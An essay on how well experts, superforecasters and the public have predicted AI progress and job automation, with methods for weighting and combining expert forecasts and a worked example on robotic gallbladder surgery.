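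That correlation rests on very few events, because only about a third of the list had happened when Alexander calculated it. Some of the 2022 dates also look better now than they did to him. The Putnam forecast of 2027 was only a couple of years too late, and 2027 is still a reasonable date for laundry. But the 2022 date for the 5 km race, 2032, looks worse now, because the 2016 respondents had been right.

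The wrong answers about poker and Python are harder to excuse, because even critics such as Armstrong, who thought little of experts' predictions, trusted experts to describe the present. Many of the 2022 respondents did not know what machines could already do, at least outside their own specialties. A specialist in image recognition, for example, may never have read about poker programs. On this evidence, a large survey of researchers is not a reliable way to learn what machines can do now, and it would be better to ask the few who work on the task in question.

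### The radiologists who were not replaced

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both dates have passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, lists the forecast as missed.

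Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400, 55% more than when Hinton made his forecast, and American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training posts. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

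Hinton's forecast made at least two claims, which failed to different degrees. One was about feasibility, that machines would read scans better than radiologists, and it was partly right. Hospitals now use software to flag likely strokes, prioritise urgent chest X-rays, look for broken bones and mark suspicious areas on mammograms. But each of these products looks for only one or a few problems, while a radiologist who is asked about a cough also has to notice a small tumour at the edge of the picture. Hinton was roughly on time if the claim is that machines read certain kinds of scan well, but too early if it is that they can take over all the reading.

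The other claim, about adoption, was that hospitals would soon need no new radiologists. It was wrong, and would have been wrong even with better software, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

Besides reading scans, radiologists advise the doctors who order them, choose which scan to do and carry out some procedures. Suppose reading takes 40% of their working week and software takes over all of it. A hospital then needs only 60% as many radiologists for the same number of scans. But if faster reading leads doctors to order two-thirds more scans, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before (0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1).

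American rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Patients could not legally use any of ten randomly chosen, authorised AI radiology products without a licensed professional. Only one product had its own billing code, and it still required human work alongside the software. Hospitals could not charge extra for using the other nine. Patients often sue radiologists, and some malpractice insurers do not cover mistakes made by AI.

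These rules may partly reflect the software's limits. The case for relaxing them would be stronger if the software read everything reliably, so feasibility and adoption are not wholly separate in this case. The number of training places also limits how many radiologists there are, so a fall in demand might lower their pay before it reduced their numbers.

Hinton made the kind of mistake that critics of outsider forecasts worry about. He knew more than almost anyone about what neural networks would soon do with images, and his view of the technology has held up fairly well. But he misjudged what radiologists do all day and who is allowed to sign a report, and any radiologist could have corrected him on both. Surveys that ask only about feasibility are designed to avoid this kind of error, though the answers suggest that some respondents still make it.

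Hinton's remark is weak evidence about outsiders in general, because it is a single case that people remember for being bold and wrong. The AI researchers' forecast that machines were fifty years from producing publishable proofs missed by much more, but hardly anyone quotes it.

### Researchers, superforecasters and the public

These results cover only AI researchers, so they don't show whether practised forecasters would have done better. Testing that would require asking both groups the same questions.

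The Forecasting Research Institute did so in 2022, in a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have since resolved. Four were about AI, three on scores in standard tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and one on winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

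| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but on every question the experts gave the true outcome at least twice the probability the superforecasters did. In this field, knowledge of AI seems to have helped more than general forecasting skill.

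Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

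In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. This fits Tichy's finding that specialists are optimistic about technology. Four questions are too few to rule out that the experts did better on AI only because progress there happened to be fast.

An earlier experiment gives a little more reason to think the experts had real knowledge. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers and superforecasters both made initial forecasts that were far too low. By the second year the researchers' calibration had improved, which optimism alone wouldn't explain, while the superforecasters still underestimated the scores.

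More recent forecasts show the same pattern. In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. For example, superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

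Todd includes his own failed forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, would be 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for errors like this. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that test scores rise by a steady number of points a year. Low scores tend to multiply, so after a rise from 2% to 4%, a score of 10% is more likely to double to 20% than to gain two points and reach 12%.

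Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they said would take six months took between six and 18 months. Their record looks worse on the website AI Forecast Ledger, where three of the four listed misses are forecasts by heads of AI companies, including one that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025. The two accounts are compatible because the website marks each forecast as a hit or a miss at its deadline, so one that comes true a few months late counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true.

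Expert forecasts of AI progress can fail within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports what the institute's monthly panel predicted, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, for the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

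The 33% score is less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems, so it means five were solved. A reader noted under the post that the leading models had solved one problem each until then, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 added two. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, but the experts' forecasts were much too low on either figure. Where experts and superforecasters on the panel disagreed, the experts again tended to expect more progress.

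People who follow AI closely can do well over short periods when they have a trend to extend. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had no more than a few years' experience in AI. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath test was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were close on a test of machine learning research, but 12.6 points too low on one of simple computer tasks. They did worse on outcomes outside the tests. They expected annualised revenue at three leading AI companies to be $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but about 0.6% did.

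None of these comparisons included surgeons, translators or shop employees, and hardly any of the questions were about a job. Test scores mostly reflect the general pace of AI, which knowledge of AI should help people forecast. They provide little evidence about how long a particular kind of work will remain unautomated after machines become capable of it in principle.

The tournament's results also offer no simple way to choose whom to trust on distant questions. Individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risks in 2100.

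## How to weigh and combine forecasts from different experts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasters were, which is a reason to combine opinions. But averaging a surgeon's date with a roboticist's wastes much of what each of them knows. If the surgeon says robots will remove gallbladders in 60 years and the roboticist says 20, the average of 40 still includes the surgeon's guess about robots and the roboticist's guess about surgery.

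It would be better to separate the experts' knowledge from their guesses before averaging the forecasts. The procedure below is one way to do that. Most of its steps respond to a problem in an earlier study, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure.

1. Decide whether the question is about feasibility or adoption. In the housework study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, many experts drifted from the first to the second, and if half a panel answers each question, the average answers neither. Asking both, one after the other, gives people somewhere to put their views on demand. The wording should also let a stranger tell whether the event has happened. Epoch AI suggests asking when AI will raise productivity on a given task by a given percentage, which no existing method can forecast.
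2. Have practitioners list the subtasks, the cases that go wrong and the standard of success. Outsiders otherwise fill the gaps with their own assumptions. The list should include details that a worker might not think worth mentioning. The computer scientists in the OECD pilots, Kalamova reports, wanted to know how heavy, large and fragile the objects were.
3. Show the AI experts this material, with video. The OECD's experts asked for a short film of someone doing the work, and suggested having a job analyst on hand to answer questions. A film of a routine case may only confirm what outsiders already imagine, so practitioners should add one that went badly. The AI experts should also write down what kind of machine they have in mind, and whether its hardware or its software is the obstacle.
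4. Ask each group only for the part it knows. Surgeons can say how often a patient's anatomy is unusual, and roboticists can say when a robot will be able to recognise it. Neither has to name a year for the whole of surgery.
5. Test everyone on seed questions, to which the organiser already knows the answers. Eminence is a poor substitute, since DellaVigna and Pope's full professors forecast no better than assistant professors.
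6. Let people exchange reasons, but only after they have answered privately, so that the most senior person does not set everyone's starting point.
7. Combine the revised answers, with more weight on the people who tend to make smaller errors.
8. Record every answer and score it later. Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 soon, so the panel should also forecast milestones two or three years away. The record should note which AI systems the experts had seen, because such knowledge can go out of date within months.

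### Testing experts with seed questions

Cooke's classical model is the best-known method for weighting experts by their answers to seed questions. Roger Cooke developed it, and risk analysts have used it for nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Each expert answers perhaps 10 to 20 seed questions and gives three numbers for each. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest number, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest.

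The three numbers mark out four slots. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer in the lowest slot, nine in each of the middle slots and one in the highest. The organiser measures how far the actual shares, s, depart from the expected shares, p, with

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, which the organiser can look up in a standard table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom).

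Calibration alone would reward experts who give enormous ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. This is the average over the questions of

Σ p ln(p/r)

where r is the fraction of the whole plausible range that each slot covers. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over everything plausible scores 0, and narrower ranges score more. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight at all.

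Here are two invented experts who answered 20 questions about percentages, so that the plausible range is always 0 to 100:

| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four slots | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Typical three numbers | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Informativeness | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 65% | 35% |

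The bold expert's answers are five times as informative, but the truth fell outside her range six times instead of the expected two, so she gets the smaller weight. If it had fallen outside ten times, five times at each end, her calibration score would have been about 0.0001 and a cut-off of 0.05 would have removed her. The organiser then takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If the cautious expert gives a 30% chance of automation by 2040 and the bold one 60%, the panel's answer is 0.65 × 30% + 0.35 × 60%, or about 41%.

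A panel on surgery needs separate tests for surgeons and roboticists, because each group should be good at a different part. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) contains two figures that could be used as test questions. Surgeons could estimate what share of keyhole abdominal operations in a national sample of American hospital patients used a robot between 2012 and 2019 (24.2%). Roboticists could estimate how often a program that was supposed to recognise the current stage of an operation agreed with the surgeon (24.6%). An organiser would have to exclude anyone who had read the paper.

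The bold expert may simply have been unlucky, since twenty questions are not many and, by the definition of the score, a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly about one time in ten. Seed questions also concern the present or recent past, and skill at answering them may not carry over to forecasts for 2045. It is therefore worth calculating the result with equal weights too. If the two results are far apart, the forecast depends on a few seed questions.

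Giving more weight to people who say they know a lot is easier, but it may skew the combined forecast towards optimism. In Tichy's surveys, the people who rated their own knowledge highly were also the most optimistic about the technology.

In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) considered a similar weighting for a survey by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, but decided against it. They had asked 1,640 Polish workers how far generative AI could automate various tasks. Respondents who did a similar task themselves tended to give higher scores, especially if they used generative AI often. Giving them extra weight would have raised the results, but Gmyrek and colleagues had no evidence that the higher scores were more accurate. They add that someone who expects AI to transform their profession completely may be well informed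 or just anxious. Few people would have received the extra weight anyway, since respondents did not report doing similar work for 91.5% of the tasks.

Questions about experience are easier to answer accurately than questions about expertise. The number of gallbladders a surgeon removed last year is a fact, but to rate her own expertise she has to compare herself with people she has never met.

### What an exchange of reasons achieves

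Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get some of the benefits of a meeting without letting high-status members dominate it. This matters for a panel on surgery, where a junior engineer might hesitate to contradict a professor.

One round may not bring experts' estimates much closer together. In the housework study, it narrowed the average spread of the ten-year estimates by about 14% (from 27.9 to 23.9 points), but the British and Japanese experts still disagreed.

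Agreement can also grow without any gain in accuracy. Suppose three people forecast 10, 20 and 60 years, then revise their forecasts to 20, 30 and 40 after a round of Delphi. The panel now looks more certain, but its average forecast is still 30 years and therefore no more accurate than before.

When experts revise their forecasts after seeing each other's, an organiser should check whether the average moved, and why. If a surgeon points out that an organ on a laboratory bench does not bleed, and the roboticists then move their forecasts to later dates, the panel has used a fact that half its members lacked. The panel has not used any such fact if everyone just moves towards the middle. Lehdonvirta and colleagues sent round the figures and the explanations together, so their results can't show which of the two changed people's minds. Sending the explanations first and the figures later would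 help to separate their effects.

### How far to move for one forecast

Most readers have no panel, only a published forecast and a rough opinion of their own. Suppose a reader expects robots to be able to remove gallbladders unaided in 30 years, with a standard deviation of 15, and then sees an outsider's forecast of 20 years. Let e be the standard deviation of the outsider's error. If both errors are roughly bell-shaped and independent, and the outsider has no bias in either direction, the weight she should put on the forecast is

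w = 15² / (15² + e²) = 225 / (225 + e²)

and her new estimate is 30 + w × (20 − 30) years. The last column of the table gives the uncertainty that remains:

| Outsider's error, e | Weight, w | New estimate | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.69 | 23.1 years | 8.3 years |
| 20 years | 0.36 | 26.4 years | 12.0 years |
| 60 years | 0.06 | 29.4 years | 14.6 years |

Calling a forecast uninformative means giving it a weight of zero, which the formula never quite does. Even a forecaster who is typically off by 60 years should shift the reader's estimate by about seven months.

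The formula can, however, give weight to a forecast that deserves none, because it assumes that the outsider's dates track the true dates, with some error added. Suppose he says "20 years" about every task. His errors might be no larger than the reader's own, in which case the formula would give him a weight of 0.5, but he would have given the same answer whether surgery was 10 years away or 50. Alexander suspected many survey respondents of something close to this. Before using the formula, it therefore helps to check whether a forecaster gives later dates to tasks that are in fact automated later.

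The obvious source for e is a track record. AI has reached seven of the 2016 survey's milestones with fairly clear outcomes, if proving theorems counts when AI did not come up with them. The median forecasts were off by about 5 years for Python, 1 for sorting lists, 0 for translation, history essays and running, 26 for the Putnam competition, and 40 for theorems. The root-mean-square error is about 18 years, but only about 2 without the two mathematical milestones.

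Researchers had expected the five other milestones within ten years and the mathematical ones after 35 and 50 years, so the error e is probably larger for longer-range forecasts. For a 20-year forecast, an e between 10 and 20 seems reasonable, but the record is too short to say more. The record also leaves out tasks that machines still cannot do, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee, for which the error is still growing.

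Disagreement among forecasters doesn't measure any error they share, such as the effect of a question's wording, so it can't replace a track record. Averaging the forecasts of a thousand researchers doesn't remove shared error either, so the average should not get a weight close to 1.

The reader should correct the forecast for any known bias before applying the formula. If outsiders' dates for physical work had been 5 years too early on average, she would treat the forecast of 20 years as 25. With an e of 20, her new estimate would be 28.2 years instead of 26.4. If she is unsure about the size of the bias, that uncertainty belongs in e. A standard deviation of 10 years for the bias would raise e² from 400 to 500, lower the weight to 0.31 and make the estimate 28.4 years.

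Nobody has a reliable estimate of this bias yet, and the two physical milestones that can be scored are too few to provide one.

### One operation, worked through

Gallbladder removal is a good example because it is a common operation and robots have already done much of it on organs outside the body. A surgeon usually works through a few small cuts, with a camera and long instruments.

The question could be when a robot will be able to do the whole operation on living patients, with nobody steering it or choosing its next step, and with a rate of serious complications no higher than an average surgeon's. This is a question about feasibility, but the answer also depends partly on permission, because only trials on patients can establish the complication rate.

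*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes the usual steps in removing a gallbladder. After making the openings, the surgeon pulls the gallbladder back, clears the tissue around its duct and artery, identifies both, and checks that the view is good enough to go on. She then clips them and frees the gallbladder from the liver. Surgeons dread mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct and cutting it. A list of movements would leave out this error, because a surgeon can make the cut perfectly but on the wrong duct.

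In that study, a surgeon at a console controlled a humanoid robot through two such operations on live pigs. The team had no clip applier that fitted the robot, so they put the clips on with ordinary keyhole instruments. A missing tool can hold up a subtask even when the surgeon can steer the robot without difficulty.

In 2025 a robot at Johns Hopkins University, working alone, completed the procedure on eight out of eight gallbladders outside the body. According to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026), the robot had learned from videos of surgeons. It performed 17 tasks in sequence, including identifying ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting. It still worked when the researchers changed its starting position or the look of the tissue.

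Robots have done less in living animals. *ArthroCut* (2026) lists supervised stitching of soft tissue and the joining of bowel in pigs among the landmarks. In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported that robot arms had removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. The team trained the robot on 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four other rabbits with ordinary instruments fitted with sensors. In the three successes, the robot controlled the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds, from the approach to the final cut. In the fourth rabbit, an arm started close to the limit of its joints, so the system stopped and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

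The surgeon still had to place the instruments beforehand. The surgeon also had to press a key to indicate which stage the operation had reached, because the program for recognising stages was so rarely right. The robot could make the movements but relied on the surgeon for their timing, and Yee and colleagues write that they do not claim full autonomy.

The team also found that practice on dead rabbits noticeably improved the robot's predictions only when the team used just a quarter of its recordings from live rabbits, so eight successes on gallbladders outside the body may be weak evidence of how a robot would perform on living patients. In simulation, as the team let more of the robot's vision system adapt to the recordings, the robot predicted the surgeon's movements better but became more dangerous. The share of runs in which an instrument strayed too far from its opening rose from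 6% to 69%. An AI expert who went by prediction error would have chosen the worst design, so practitioners should define success.

The sensors also provide some of the data that usually goes unrecorded during an operation. They captured the position of the instruments and how far their jaws were open, but not how hard the surgeon pulled.

No one seems to have surveyed surgeons about what a robot would still need before it could do this operation, so their views have to come from scattered statements. Nordqvist mentions a 2026 paper on liability from SAGES, an American society of surgeons, which calls for clearer standards for validating such systems, monitoring them and getting patients' consent. He also cites a prediction, from a review in a urology journal, that AI will first help surgeons, for example by recognising anatomy and catching errors early. He himself lists bleeding, moving tissue,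 varied anatomy and complications among the difficulties that living patients add.

Engineers describe a similar gap. *SurgAM* (2026) says that even the best systems typically lack a deep understanding of tissue, so they are vulnerable when it deforms unexpectedly. According to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), autonomous surgery remains largely confined to academic research. Bloem guessed in 2017 that unfamiliar situations would be the hardest part of surgery for a machine, and that guess has held up well.

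**A combined range.** Every probability in this table is an assumption, chosen to show the method:

| Condition | Who estimates it | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots can do the routine steps in living patients | Roboticists | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| If so, they also cope with bleeding and unusual anatomy | Both groups | 25% | 55% | 80% |
| If so, trials show that they are as safe as surgeons | Surgeons and trial specialists | 30% | 65% | 90% |
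| **All three** | Multiply | **5%** | **30%** | **68%** |

A straight line between the last two columns reaches 50% in about 2041, 15 years away. Estimating the middle row requires both groups, because surgeons know which emergencies occur and how often, and roboticists can judge when a robot might handle each one. The panel should spend much of its discussion on that row, because halving its 80% would also halve the chance by 2046, from 68% to 34%.

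The organiser can now treat the panel's 15 years as a forecast and apply the discounting formula. Suppose she starts, like the reader above, from 30 years with a standard deviation of 15, and assumes that the panel's error is also 15 years. The weight is 0.5, the combined estimate is 22.5 years and the remaining standard deviation is about 10.6 years. The date then has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between 2038 and 2059. This calculation is valid only if her starting estimate comes from evidence that the panel did not use, such as how long it took to build robots that could do other manual jobs. If the panel had already considered those cases, she would be counting them twice.

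She could also test whether the panel deserves the weight she gives it by asking it how likely a robot is, by the end of 2028, to remove the gallbladders of ten live pigs in a row without a person choosing the stages of each operation.

### Two indices that join both kinds of knowledge

The ILO and the OECD have both tried to combine knowledge of jobs with knowledge of AI for whole economies. Their indices measure exposure, which is the extent to which current AI could do the work, but do not forecast when that work will be automated.

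The ILO began with the workers. Respondents scored tasks drawn from their own broad occupational group, such as "craft workers" or "professionals", from "not automatable" to "fully automatable" by generative AI. They covered 2,861 tasks. A panel of specialists then reviewed 608 of the average scores and changed those they disagreed with. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, looked at both scores for each task and proposed a final one, and the team used the reviewed tasks to adjust the rest. The largest disagreements included these, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

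| Task | Workers | Specialists | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding by various methods | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running a card game with bets | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimating a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Keeping records of children's classes | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The specialists were surely right about welding, since a program that produces text and images cannot do the physical work. The workers may have been thinking of factory robots, and half of all respondents had never used generative AI. In this case, the specialists corrected a mistake about AI, as the method is meant to have them do.

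However, the two groups did not really combine knowledge of the work with knowledge of AI. Most of the workers surveyed were rating tasks they did not do. Gmyrek and colleagues chose the specialists for their understanding of labour markets and did not require expertise in designing AI, arguing that technologists tend to overstate what machines can do at work. The specialists also saw the workers' average before giving their own scores, which may have pulled their scores towards it. The two language models' final scores had a correlation of 0.96, but both models had seen the same pair of human scores, so their agreement is weak evidence that the final scores were right.

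*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) instead compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires in nine areas: language, social interaction, problem-solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence (Digital Watch, *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*). Occupations with a smaller total gap are more exposed. Office work has the smallest gap. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives gaps of 2.0 for production work, 2.6 for sales and 5.8 for legal work, and places ophthalmologists and anaesthetists among the least exposed.

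This design separates knowledge of AI from knowledge of jobs, so when AI improves, the OECD can update its AI capability ratings without changing its descriptions of jobs. It needs to update the ratings often, since it finalised them in November 2024 and issued them as a trial version. A total score can also hide the fact that AI lacks an ability the job requires, as equal weighting could in the OECD's pilot studies.

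The two indices can give opposite impressions of the same job. Welding scores almost nothing on the ILO index, which covers only generative AI. Production work, the American category that includes welders, has one of the smallest gaps on the OECD index, which also counts robots and machine vision. A welder deciding whether to retrain would need to know which technologies each index covers before reading its score.

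Older indices differ just as much. ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) correlates several of them with wages across occupations. Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56, so low-paid jobs look most at risk, while a 2018 index based on progress in particular AI abilities has a correlation of +0.54. The brief also rescales and averages the indices, which gives a correlation of +0.30. But averaging measures that define exposure differently has the same weakness as averaging forecasts from a panel in which half the members answer about feasibility and half about adoption.

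The ILO and OECD indexes don't give dates, so no later event can clearly show that one of their scores was wrong. The ILO could easily change that by asking its workers and specialists how likely AI is to do each of, say, fifty of the tasks to a stated standard by 2030, and then publishing the Brier scores for their answers.
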